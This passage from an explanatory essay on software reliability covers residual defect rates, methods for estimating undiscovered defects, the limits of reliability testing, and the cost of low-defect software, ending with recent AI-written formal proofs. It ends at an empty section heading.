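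Xuejun Yang and three colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several other compilers with Csmith, their tool that writes random C programs, compiles each one with different compilers and compares the results. In 2011, after three years of testing, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested other than CompCert sometimes produced wrong code without warning. CompCert had errors too, but only in unproved parts or where the proof's description of the processor was incomplete. Csmith then ran for about six years of processor time on a newer version of CompCert without finding any wrong code.

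This is stronger evidence than the company records, because outsiders counted the errors and used the same kind of test on every compiler. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than its main rivals, so less can go wrong. But the smaller number of optimisations can't easily explain why the errors in CompCert were outside the proved core, since the same team wrote the whole compiler.

### Method or selection?

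Publication bias is likely here too, since organisations rarely give conference talks about failed projects. To find out whether the methods themselves reduce defects, we need to compare similar teams with and without them, or one team's work before and after it adopted them.

Selby, Basili and Baker (1986), in *Cleanroom Software Development*, ran the closest thing to a controlled trial. Fifteen teams of three students had six weeks to write the same electronic mail system. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982 and could not run their own programs, while five teams in 1983 used conventional methods, including testing and debugging. Selby tested both groups' intermediate versions and then ran each final program through 50 random user sessions.

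The Cleanroom programs met the requirements more completely, and all ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the five conventional teams. The Cleanroom programs also passed a larger share of the test sessions when repeats of the same failure were left out. When Selby and colleagues included repeats, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Users would probably want repeats counted, because a failure affects them each time it recurs.

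Cleanroom teams with more programming language experience also tended to pass more test sessions, with a correlation of 0.66. The trial suggests that students can write decent programs without running them, but it did not measure defects per KLOC, and the programs were only 800 to 2,300 lines long.

Results from other organisations suggest smaller gains than the headline figures. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center used Cleanroom for a 40 KLOC satellite program, and Linger reports a 50% improvement in quality. Testers still found 4.5 errors per KLOC. Shari Lawrence Pfleeger and Les Hatton independently assessed CDIS in 1997 and considered the evidence on the benefits of formal methods inconclusive.

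The Team Software Process data from Nichols and colleagues also suggest that 0.06 is unrepresentative. At their organisation B, the checks from personal review to unit testing would leave about 11% of coding defects if each check worked independently. If engineers introduced 75 defects per KLOC, which is SEI's lowest planning figure, about 8 would remain. Even if the compiler caught half, 4 per KLOC would reach later tests. Davis's organisations found an average of only 0.4 per KLOC in system testing. Integration tests may explain some of the gap, but the teams that gave conference talks were probably much better than typical users of the same process.

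Sommerville (2008), in *Cleanroom experience*, notes that most reports of Cleanroom's success came from the people who developed it. The method seems to work for skilled and committed engineers, but nobody has established whether other organisations could get the same results. Sommerville found no recent reports of its use.

Careful specification and reading probably do reduce defects, perhaps by half or more. The evidence does not show that these practices would bring an ordinary team down to 0.1 defects per KLOC. Skilled teams, clear tasks, few users and short counting periods all contributed to the published rates. The case for formal proof is stronger, because seL4 and CompCert allow comparisons within a single program.

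### The Mars rover: millions of lines and one landing

None of these programs had more than 200,000 lines. The software that landed NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars in August 2012 had a few million lines, more than all earlier Mars missions combined. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover, tried to remove the most dangerous kinds of defect and limit the damage from the rest, because it could not prove all of the code correct or have people read it line by line.

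JPL studied software problems on earlier missions and wrote a short set of coding rules to prevent them. No more than 31 rules applied to mission-critical code, and tools could check most of them automatically. One rule required every loop to have a fixed limit on its repetitions so that it could not run forever. Every night, four static analysis tools examined the whole program. Their reports overlapped surprisingly little, so it was worth running all four.

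Programmers had to answer every report from a tool or a reviewer. In 145 reviews between 2008 and 2012, they dealt with about 10,000 comments from colleagues and 30,000 from tools. About 84% of these, or some 33,600, led to changes in the code. That would be 11 changes per KLOC if the program had three million lines, but many of the changes may have removed risky coding habits rather than actual defects. Programmers objected to 12% of the reports, and the final review overruled a third of those objections.

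The rover also runs 120 tasks in parallel, and some faults appear only when the tasks take turns in certain orders. Testers can try only a few of the possible orders, so JPL used a model checker, Spin, which searches systematically for an order that breaks a stated rule. Such a search can be more reliable than a human proof. For example, researchers once published an algorithm for a shared queue with a four-page proof, and both were wrong. It took months to discover this by formalising the proof, but JPL's tools can find the flaw in about 12 seconds.

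Engineers also assumed that some defects would remain and took precautions against them. About 2% of the code was assertions, which check for conditions that should never occur. On earlier missions, engineers had switched these off after testing, but on Curiosity they left them on during the flight. If one failed, the spacecraft would normally enter a safe state and wait for engineers on Earth to investigate.

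The landing lasted only minutes, which left no time to wait, so a second computer stood ready to take over. Running the same program on both would have given little protection against a software fault, as simulator runs with the Shuttle's four identical computers had shown. JPL therefore wrote a simpler landing program for the backup and called it "second chance". The main computer landed the rover without help from the backup. But the landing software flew only once, and it could have succeeded even with many undiscovered defects.

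## Estimating the defects nobody has found yet

JPL's engineers prepared Curiosity for software defects without knowing how many there were. People who must decide whether a program is ready, or how much protection it needs, would like an estimate. They can apply a defect rate from past projects, or estimate the number of hidden defects from the pattern in which the known ones were found. They can also measure how often the program fails, which matters more to its users than the number of defects.

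### Rules of thumb from spacecraft software

In *Software Safety*, a set of undated slides, Gerard Holzmann puts the defects left after testing at 1 to 10 per KLOC for a good development process and 0.1 to 1 for a great one. Holzmann created Spin, the model checker that JPL ran on Curiosity's software. The slides cite no source for the two ranges, but other evidence fits them fairly well. The median of 4.3 in the review of 109 projects is in the first range, and the Shuttle's 0.7 in 1988 is in the second. The ranges are so wide that a million-line program from a "good" process could contain anything from 1,000 to 10,000 defects.

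Holzmann has also given single figures, including an estimate of about two residual defects per KLOC, reported in Communications of the ACM. In an appendix to NASA's 2009 study of flight software complexity, he cites unnamed industry statistics for a rate of 0.1 per KLOC under a really good but expensive process. The study's main text includes a diagram, based on a 1992 conference paper by Eick, Loader and colleagues, that tracks defects through a project and ends with two per KLOC.

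| Stage | Introduced per KLOC | Removed per KLOC | Passed on per KLOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Design | 23 | 20 | 5 |
| Coding | 46 | 26 | 25 |
| Testing | 1 | 24 | 2 |

In this example, the developers introduce 76 defects per KLOC and remove 74, leaving two. If they removed 73, three would remain, which is 50% more. Since a small change in how many defects a team removes can greatly change how many are left, a typical rate is a poor guide to any particular program.

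### Nine fatal defects in a million lines

People sometimes quote a more detailed estimate, in which a million lines of well-made software contain 900 benign defects, 90 of medium severity and 9 that could be fatal. These numbers appear to come from the same NASA study, where they are part of a "thought experiment" and are not counts from a real program. The study assumes one residual defect per KLOC, or 1,000 in a million lines, and that each step up in severity has a tenth as many defects as the one below.

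Holzmann's appendix applies the same tenfold rule to the lower rate of 0.1 defects per KLOC. A million lines would then contain 100 defects, with only one or two in the most serious class. Different definitions may explain part of the gap between one and nine, because Holzmann counts only defects that show up after delivery, while the thought experiment includes all that remain in the code.

The rule itself has some support. Holzmann writes that it seems to match data from some of NASA's larger unmanned missions, such as Cassini. On the Shuttle, about 1 in 50 errors in the ascent and entry software threatened the crew or vehicle, which is twice the share that the rule implies. The rule may be accurate to within a factor of a few, but "9" is much more precise than that. A blog post, also called *Software Safety*, drops the original label from the 900, 90 and 9 and attributes them, along with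 the tenfold rule, to "our experience".

Defects that are harmless alone can also become dangerous in combination. A hundred defects form 4,950 pairs, too many for testers to try systematically. Holzmann believes that nearly all software failures in space missions began with unexpected combinations of minor events. On Mars Global Surveyor, for example, an update to some settings reached only one of the spacecraft's two computers. This did no harm, because the old settings still worked. But when controllers corrected the mismatch, one value went to the wrong place in memory and overwrote another important setting. NASA later lost contact with the spacecraft.

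### Two reviewers, one program

Estimating the defects in a particular program requires evidence from that program. One method comes from ecologists, who estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Suppose two reviewers read the same program separately. The first finds 25 defects, the second finds 20, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 25, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the defects in the program, the program has 50, because 20 is 40% of 50.

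```
total = found by A × found by B / found by both
      = 25 × 20 / 10 = 50
```

The reviewers found 35 different defects between them (25 + 20 − 10), so about 15 remain. With lists this short, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the overlap had been 8 instead of 10, the estimate would have been about 26 remaining defects, and if it had been 12, about 9.

McConnell's *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking* applies the formula to testers' defect reports, split into two pools. In its example, one pool contains 400 defects, the other 350, and 150 are in both. The formula gives a total of 933. Testers have found 600 of these, so about 333 remain. McConnell allows any split, even by day of the week, as long as the pools are independent and both cover the whole product.

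Independence means that a defect on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. If both reviewers notice the same obvious mistakes, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. If they specialise, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high. Had the first read mainly the calculations and the second mainly the screen displays, they might have had only two defects in common, and the formula would have given a total of 250. Dividing reports by day can cause either error. The same testers miss the same kinds of defect on Monday and Tuesday, which makes the estimate too low. But if a programmer fixes a defect reported on Monday overnight, nobody can report it again on Tuesday, which makes the estimate too high.

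### Planted defects

A manager can also have someone plant defects in the program without telling the testers where they are. Suppose the testers find 40 of 50 planted defects, or 80%, along with 200 real ones. If they have also found 80% of the real defects, there were 250 to begin with, and 50 remain.

This works only if the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones. They are probably easier, which would make the estimate too low. If the testers had found only half of the real defects, 200 would remain instead of 50.

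McConnell recommends planting defects of every severity across the whole product, but also creating each one by adding only a line or two, so that programmers can remove it safely. These recommendations conflict somewhat. Some of the worst defects in the Shuttle software were omissions, such as the missing check on the interconnect module's case number, and programmers can't imitate an omission by adding a line. Someone may also forget to remove a planted defect, or introduce a new defect while removing it.

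### Extending the curve

If a company records when testers find each defect, it can estimate how many remain from how quickly discoveries slow down. This is called a reliability growth model. In a simple version, testers find 40 defects in the first week and 24 in the second. If each week brings 60% as many as the week before, the total will be 40 / (1 − 0.6), or 100. They have found 64, so 36 remain. Orr's rule that about 6% of the Shuttle's errors surfaced each year describes a curve of the same kind.

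The calculation assumes that testing stays equally intense, that repairs introduce no new defects and that all defects are equally easy to find. If half the testers went on holiday in the second week, the team would find fewer defects, and the curve would wrongly suggest that the program was nearly clean. Bad fixes also make the estimate too low, because the curve leaves out defects that programmers have yet to introduce.

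Other growth models predict the time until the next failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives an example from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 seconds of running, the model predicted an average of 289 seconds until the next failure. After 130 failures and 74,364 seconds, it predicted 1,054 seconds, which is less than 4 times as long after nearly 12 times as much running.

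Littlewood found diminishing returns like these in every data set that the Centre for Software Reliability in London had analysed. Returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair improves the program less. The program also fails less often as it improves, so testers wait longer to find each new fault.

No single growth model works well for every program, and Littlewood knows of no way to choose the best one in advance. But engineers can make predictions with several models, compare them with the failures that follow, and keep the models that predict accurately. This often works for ordinary levels of reliability. For safety-critical software, Littlewood worries most that the latest repair may have introduced a fault worse than the one it removed. Engineers cannot detect this from a curve fitted to earlier failures.

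### A program with 100 known defects

The program in the earlier example of why testing stalls had 50 easy defects and 50 hard ones. Each check found 70% of the easy defects and 10% of the hard ones. Because we know the program contains 100 defects, we can use it to test all three methods.

Two independent reviewers would each find 40 defects. About 25 would be on both lists, and nearly all of those would be easy to find. The formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 25, or 64 defects. For the growth curve, testers would find 40 defects in the first week and 15 new ones in the second, and 40 / (1 − 15/40) is also 64. The two calculations are equivalent because the 15 new defects are the second reviewer's 40 minus the 25 already known. For the third method, if all the planted defects are easy to find, testers would find 70% of them and 40 real ones, which implies a total of 40 / 0.7, or about 57.

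| Method | Real defects found | Estimated to remain | Actually remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 55 | 9 | 45 |
| Growth curve after two weeks | 55 | 9 | 45 |
| Planted defects after one week | 40 | 17 | 60 |

The estimates are too low by a factor of three to five, even though the reviewers worked separately and nobody made a bad fix. Hard-to-find defects rarely appear on any reviewer's list, so they have little effect on the calculations.

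McConnell suggests combining methods to gain confidence. In the example with two pools of reports, the estimates are 700 to 1,000 defects from the company's past projects, 933 from the pools, and 967 from planted defects. McConnell concludes that the true number is near the top of the range. But the last two estimates could agree because both methods miss the same hard-to-find defects, and the rates from past projects also count only defects that somebody found. The actual total could therefore be well above 1,000, and it is usually safer to treat these estimates as minimums.

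### Few defects can still cause many failures

Even if we knew the correct number of defects in a program, we would not know how often it will fail. When someone on a mailing list asked for research linking defect density to failure frequency, Thomas (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, recommended Ed Adams's 1984 study of IBM products. The developers of Cleanroom used the same data to justify random testing.

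Adams sorted the faults in nine products by the average time a user would run the program before each fault caused a failure. Littlewood reprints the results, and the table below scales those for the first product to about 1,000 faults. The last column follows from the other two, since a fault that appears every five years causes 1,000 times as many failures as one that appears every 5,000 years.

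| Average time before a given fault appears | Faults | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 342 | 0.7% |
| 1,600 years | 288 | 1.7% |
| 500 years | 178 | 3.4% |
| 160 years | 103 | 6.3% |
| 50 years | 50 | 9.6% |
| 16 years | 21 | 12.7% |
| 5 years | 12 | 23.1% |
| 19 months | 7 | 42.5% |

If one program contained only the 19 faults in the last two rows, and another of equal length contained the remaining 982, the second would have about 50 times the defect density of the first. But the first would fail nearly twice as often, with a user seeing a failure about every 8 weeks, compared with every 15 weeks for the second.

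Testing and early use remove the frequent faults first, so a mature program is more like the second one. We can't judge its reliability well from its defect density unless we also know which defects are left and how many people use it.

### What failure-free running can prove

Engineers can avoid this problem by measuring failures directly. Suppose a program fails at random, at an average rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it will run for n hours without failing is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn equals 3. So after n hours without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below 3/n per hour. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

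| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free running, 95% confidence | Failure-free running, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 53 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 3,400 years | 5,300 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 525,000 years |

The last row is the requirement for flight controls on civil aircraft. Adams's rarest faults each cause one failure in 5,000 years of continuous running, or about 44 million hours. Even one such fault in a critical function would cause failures at more than 20 times the allowed rate.

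Testers can save time by running many copies at once, because the hours add up. With 1,000 copies, the 342,000 years become 342. But the calculation also depends on three conditions, and if any of them fails, the program will seem more reliable than it is:

- The test inputs must resemble those the program will meet in use. A long test proves little about rare emergencies if it doesn't include them in realistic proportions.
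- Testers must recognise every failure. In Basili and Selby's experiment they noticed only 70% of the faults visible in their output. If they noticed 70% of failures here, the limit would rise from 3/n to 4.3/n.
- Nobody may change the program. Littlewood's cautious advice is to treat it as new after every repair and start counting again from zero.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit by asking how well past success predicts future success. If we know nothing else about a program and begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, its chance of surviving a further t hours after t0 failure-free hours is t0 / (t0 + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. To be 99% sure that it will survive a ten-hour flight, we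 would need 990 failure-free hours. That is achievable, but a 1% chance of failure per flight would be far too high for an airline.

### Ways around the limit

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered whether anything could shorten the tests enough for aircraft. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten times stricter than the last row of the table. At that rate, a single computer would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 computers at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

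Butler and Finelli then tried a reliability growth model. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed faults from a small program one at a time and measured the chance of failure per input, which fell from 0.98 to 0.00077 over six stages. Butler and Finelli fitted a line to these results, with each repair making failures about four times rarer. To reach their target for a program that handles ten inputs a second, testers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Its closeness to the 342,000 years in the table is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things.

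The fitted line was also optimistic. Over the last three steps, the chance of failure fell by a factor of only about 1.5 for each fault removed. At that rate, testers would have to remove around 65 more faults instead of 17.

Some hardware engineers achieve very high reliability by using several components that seldom fail at the same time. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write programs for the same task. Experiments have found that such programs fail together more often than chance would predict, partly because the teams make similar mistakes. Littlewood adds that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. If one program fails on an input, that input is probably difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too. Having two programs does help, but nobody can assume that two failure rates of 1 in 10,000 multiply to 1 in 100 million.

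A complex program with a very simple backup may be a better choice. Suppose engineers have shown that the main program fails on at most 1 in 10,000 of the occasions when people need it. They have also tried to prove that the backup has no faults, and they estimate a 1 in 100 chance that it has any. If the main program's failures are independent of whether the backup is faulty, the chance that the whole system fails is at most 1 in a million, even if we pessimistically assume that a faulty backup always fails when the main program does. Littlewood considers this kind of independence more plausible than independence between the failures of two complex programs. But the 1 in 100 figure is still a matter of judgement.

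Experts also relied on judgement at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code. A protection system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers measure its failures per demand instead of per hour. The original requirement was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Experts concluded from the development process, the tests and an extensive static analysis that the evidence supported only 1 in 1,000. This rate was judged acceptable after a review of the station's other safety measures. Testers would need about 46,000 demands without a failure to show 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence, and engineers later ran a test of this kind on the Sizewell software.

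The limit seems to be much less of an obstacle when the target is modest and each test is short, as at Sizewell. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day, with each input taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.3 years of testing to meet a target that would take an aircraft computer 1.14 million years. They note that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, so few would benefit this much. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this is unlikely to be practical in every case. Ashmore also argues that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that tests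 can limit the rate of dangerous failures, but not to the level that aircraft electronics require.

DO-178B, a 1992 standard for aircraft software that Littlewood quotes, sets no numerical requirement for software errors because the available methods could not provide enough confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a similar refusal to endorse methods that predict reliability from development records, including the rate at which people detect defects. Instead of setting a number, DO-178B prescribes how developers should work. Littlewood accepts that good practice is necessary for extremely reliable software but sees no evidence that it is sufficient.

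Software may still be extremely reliable. The service records of several civil aircraft have supported the reliability claims that engineers made before the aircraft entered service. But those records didn't exist when the engineers made their claims, and equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket.

### New searches of old code

All these estimates depend on how people have searched so far. Csmith's random programs exposed hundreds of compiler bugs because they contained combinations of instructions that human testers were unlikely to write. An estimate based on two human reviewers would probably have missed most of these bugs, because faults that neither reviewer has a real chance of noticing do not affect the estimate.

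AI systems that search for security flaws could have a similar effect on programs that people have tested and used for decades. A long list of new flaws would not necessarily show that earlier defect rates were wrong. Suppose an AI system found 500 flaws in a program of ten million lines, or 0.05 per KLOC. Even at the lowest rate in Holzmann's range for a great process, a program that size would contain 1,000 defects. The list would be evidence against a claim that the program was nearly free of defects, but it would fit most of the published rates.

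The list would also leave out most ordinary mistakes, such as the error in the railway company's refund rule. So a count of security flaws gives only a minimum for the total number of defects, which could be many times higher.

Researchers could get a better estimate by giving the AI system an old version of a program and using the security flaws that people reported in later years as the first reviewer's list. Suppose that list had 100 flaws, and the system found 40 of them plus 200 that nobody had reported. The formula would give 100 × 240 / 40, or 600 flaws in total. People and the AI system would have found 300 between them, leaving another 300 unknown.

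Researchers would have to confirm that the 200 new flaws were real, because false alarms would make the estimate too high. They would also need to know whether the AI system had learned about the old flaws from its training data. If it had, it might report flaws it could not have found by searching, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

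## What the lowest defect rates cost

NASA first expected the Shuttle's software to cost $20 million. By the first flight in 1981, NASA had spent about $200 million on it, according to Tomayko's *Computers in Spaceflight* (1988). Praxis wrote the 10,000 lines of Tokeneer in 260 person-days, which would cost well under $1 million. The Shuttle's software was about 40 times as long, but it also cost far more per line.

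### A common price per line

To compare costs fairly, the table below charges $135,000 for every person-year of 220 working days and gives all costs in 1996 money. The rate is based on Fishman's 1996 report that the group responsible for PASS had 260 people and a budget of $35 million a year, or about $135,000 per person. A few years earlier, according to the National Research Council, NASA was paying Intermetrics $3.2 million a year for 24 people to check the software independently, or about $133,000 per person.

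The figures for ordinary software come from COCOMO, a cost model that Barry Boehm published in 1981 after studying 63 projects. It has one formula for simple programs by small teams and another for programs that must fit particular hardware and strict operating rules:

```
simple program:              person-months = 2.4 × KLOC^1.05
tightly constrained program: person-months = 3.6 × KLOC^1.20
```

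A simple program of 10 KLOC would take 27 person-months. A tightly constrained program of 420 KLOC, the length of the Shuttle's software, would take about 5,060 person-months, or 422 person-years.

| Program | Reported or estimated cost | Lines | Person-days per KLOC | 1996 dollars per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokeneer | 260 person-days | 10,000 | 26 | 16 |
| Simple program (COCOMO) | 27 person-months | 10,000 | 49 | 30 |
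| CompCert, with proof | 3 person-years | 5,900 | 112 | 69 |
| Constrained program (COCOMO) | 422 person-years | 420,000 | 221 | 136 |
| seL4, proof only | 20 person-years | 8,700 | 506 | 310 |
| Shuttle, up to first flight | $200 million | 400,000 | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Shuttle, one year, about 1992 | Over $100 million | 490,000 | Over 370 | Over 230 |
| Shuttle, PASS group only, 1996 | $35 million a year | 420,000 | 136 | 83 |

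The Shuttle's dollar totals include equipment, so the person-days in the first two Shuttle rows are equivalents, not actual labor counts. Older dollars were converted assuming that US prices rose 2.5-fold between the late 1970s and 1996, and 12% between 1992 and 1996.

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about three person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert. By Leroy's account, only about 14% of those lines are the compiler itself, so the table divides by 5,900 lines. For seL4, *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) gives 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. Klein and colleagues put about nine of those years into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Excluding those nine years, the proof cost about $170 per line of code.

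A line of SPARK and a line of C don't represent the same amount of work, and COCOMO leaves out the work on requirements. Differences of less than a factor of two in this table therefore mean little.

### Why NASA's figures differ

Before the first flight, NASA spent $500 per line in dollars of the time. Tomayko attributes the overrun to more than 2,000 changes to the requirements between 1975 and 1981. The total also seems to include software tools for the development laboratory. In the mid-1970s IBM had as many people writing these tools as writing PASS, and the tools eventually exceeded a million lines. Counting those lines too lowers the cost from $1,250 per line to about $360.

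The two yearly figures cover different work. The "well over $100 million" that the National Research Council reported in 1993 includes about $60 million for the contractors who developed the flight software and $24 million for the laboratory that tested it with flight hardware. The rest presumably went to main engine software, adapting the program to each mission and other support. Fishman's $35 million apparently covers only the group that wrote and tested PASS, so it would exclude Rockwell's backup program, the laboratory and the independent check.

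Most of the program stayed the same from year to year. The 1990 and 1991 releases changed 28,000 and 32,000 lines, so at $100 million a year, each changed line cost over $3,000, though that money also paid for retesting the unchanged lines. If NASA spent between $35 million and $100 million in each of the 30 years after the first flight, the total was $1 billion to $3 billion, or two to six times the cost of the original software in the same dollars.

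### Does quality pay for itself?

Software specialists adopted the slogan "Quality is free" from manufacturing, where it came from the title of Philip Crosby's 1979 book. They argue that removing defects early saves enough later work to cover the cost of the extra care. Jones reports that projects with high removal efficiency also tend to be cheaper and finish sooner. In the logs of the Personal Software Process course, defects found by rereading code took far less time to find and fix than those found in unit tests. John Munson, a software engineer whom Fishman interviewed, said that 80% of the cost of ordinary software comes after the first version.

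The 13,000 to 25,000 hours of testing in the Dr. Dobb's example equal 33 to 63 person-days per KLOC, while the whole Tokeneer project took 26. Advocates of early defect removal wrote the example as an illustration, but it shows how a careful project could take less effort overall.

Hall and Chapman report that Praxis produced 7 lines per person-day on SHOLIS, 11 on Project A, 13 on CDIS and 28 on MULTOS CA. At the price used in the table, MULTOS CA cost $22 per line and CDIS $48, although CDIS had almost 20 times the known defect density. This shows that a low defect rate need not be expensive, but it doesn't prove that fewer defects caused the lower cost, because the programs did different jobs and Praxis gained experience between them.

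Other engineers expect each further tenfold cut in defects to cost more than the last. The earlier program with 50 easy and 50 hard defects illustrates why. If the team only repeats the same test, it needs 16 stages to get from 100 defects to 10, and another 22 to get from 10 to 1. But if it alternates the test with the inspection that finds mostly hard defects, each tenfold cut takes four stages.

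Both arguments can therefore be right, depending on what the team does next. Repeating a check soon becomes expensive, while adding a different kind of check may keep the cost of each tenfold cut in defects roughly constant. But a team eventually runs out of new kinds of check. A fault that appears only when two engine failures occur a second apart can escape both reading and testing.

Demonstrating a low failure rate is a separate expense from achieving it. Each tenfold reduction in the rate to be demonstrated takes ten times as many hours of failure-free running and costs ten times as much, even if the program was already good enough before the test began.

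The table supports the claim that "quality is free" at the lower end. Tokeneer cost about half as much per line as COCOMO predicts for a simple program of its size, though Praxis had unusually skilled engineers and better tools than most of Boehm's projects. CompCert cost about twice the prediction for a simple program, and the seL4 proof alone cost about ten times the prediction. The Shuttle cost nine times the prediction for a constrained program, but frequent changes and the extra tools account for much of the difference.

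Boehm's fuller model suggests a gentler increase. It multiplies development cost by 0.75 when a failure would be a slight inconvenience and by 1.40 when it could kill people, so the most careful projects cost less than twice as much as the least careful. According to McConnell, who used Jones's data, projects finish soonest when they remove about 95% of their defects and take longer when they remove more. An ordinary team that removes 85% of its defects can probably improve at little or no net cost. A team that wants to match the Shuttle software's defect rate can expect to pay more, and to continue paying more even after errors become rare.

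### Why "cost per defect" misleads

Companies often judge a check by dividing its cost by the number of defects it finds. Jones has long objected that this makes good software look expensive, because much of the cost of testing doesn't depend on how many defects there are. Suppose writing and running the tests for the ticketing program costs $10,000, and each repair costs $100.

| | Careless team | Careful team |
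|---|---|---|
| Writing and running tests | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Defects found | 100 | 5 |
| Repairs | $10,000 | $500 |
| Total | $20,000 | $10,500 |
| Cost per defect | $200 | $2,100 |

The careful team spends about half as much, but its cost per defect is more than ten times as high, and would be infinite if the team had made no mistakes.

The same arithmetic weakens some of the evidence for removing defects early. Late tests find fewer defects than early ones, so their cost per defect would be higher even if every repair took equally long. The course logs don't have this problem, because the engineers timed their work on each defect separately. The Dr. Dobb's example, with its 10 to 20 hours per defect, may have it. If those hours include setting up and running the tests, halving the number of defects would save less than half the hours.

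NASA faced a similar problem with its independent check. It had already cut the staff from 40 people to 24, and managers argued that the reduction in risk did not justify the remaining $3.2 million a year, about 3% of the software budget. As the software became safer, the check would find fewer defects, so its cost per defect would rise. Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, had warned against cutting expensive tests late in the programme, because even a small change can cause errors elsewhere. It would be better to compare the check's yearly cost with the expected cost of the accidents it prevents, but NASA would have needed a reliable estimate of a very small risk.

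### What the money bought besides labour

The Shuttle team's requirements were far from stable when it wrote the original program. They became stable later, and keeping them that way took people and paperwork. In 1981 NASA and IBM were processing 20 change requests a week, and in 1983 IBM still had 30 to 40 people analysing them. A new requirement took two years on average to go into use. By 1996 the specifications ran to 40,000 pages, about one page for every ten lines of code. Controlling requirements this way was practical because there was a single customer, so one board could reject requests for features that would not fit in memory.

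NASA also bought equipment that most software companies would never need. The development laboratory began with five mainframes connected to three real flight computers. Testers could pause the flight software mid-run, inspect or alter its memory, and continue. The tools also had bugs. Days before a flight in June 1983, an IBM employee found one in the latest version of the compiler, and engineers had to check more than 200 modules already recompiled with it.

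Tomayko reports that verification took 35% of IBM's software budget. The verification group was almost half the size of the development group and ran 1,020 tests on the software for the first flight.

Some of the reliability depended on the crews, who worked around known faults. When a fault was harmless enough and expensive to fix, NASA sometimes left it in and wrote a note for the astronauts. By June 1983, descriptions of such exceptions filled more than 200 pages. A company with thousands of customers could not expect them all to learn a list like that.

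The hardest asset to copy was the team's record of past errors. A new project could hire similar people and buy similar simulators, but it would have no such history for its own program. Fishman describes a database of every error over almost 20 years, including how each was found and why earlier checks had missed it. The team used it to predict how many errors each new version should contain. If reviewers and testers found fewer, they investigated until the results and the prediction agreed.

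### Proofs written by AI

Labour was the main cost of formal proof, and AI has greatly reduced it. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. A small, trusted program checks every step, rejects invalid proofs and makes the model try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced results for 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests programs for crashes by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs. This "fuzz testing" tries only a sample of inputs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and its AI model Claude wrote proofs that the programs behave properly on every input up to a fixed size.

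EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the guarantee. For 239 test programs built from the libraries, any input under 64 MB will let the program exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover programs that:

- Anthropic compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor
- run as a single thread
- contain all their code in one file
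- have a fixed amount of memory and run on a mathematical model of Linux.

The proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs don't reach. Claude also fixed bugs in some libraries before proving them safe, so those proofs apply to the repaired code. Claude failed on some targets, whose specifications Anthropic is publishing, so the 123 libraries are the successes rather than a random sample.

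*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports the total length of the proofs. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines of proof per person-year, so at that rate 180 million lines would take 18,000 person-years and cost $2.4 billion in 1996 money. Claude's project took a few weeks. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because an AI may write longer proofs than a person would, and the absence of crashes is a much narrower property than the full correctness the seL4 team proved. Even so, no team of people could have done the work in a few weeks. EconoTimes gives no price for the computing, so the work cannot go in the cost table.

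The project also addressed more than crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The interpreter's results matched standard Python's on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. The rest, up to about 850 programs, were known edge cases.

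Other groups have used AI in similar ways. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete program on x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, which is harder to model than RISC-V. Experts guided the AI models. Like Anthropic, the two companies verified compiled code, so their proof doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

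### What people still had to write and check

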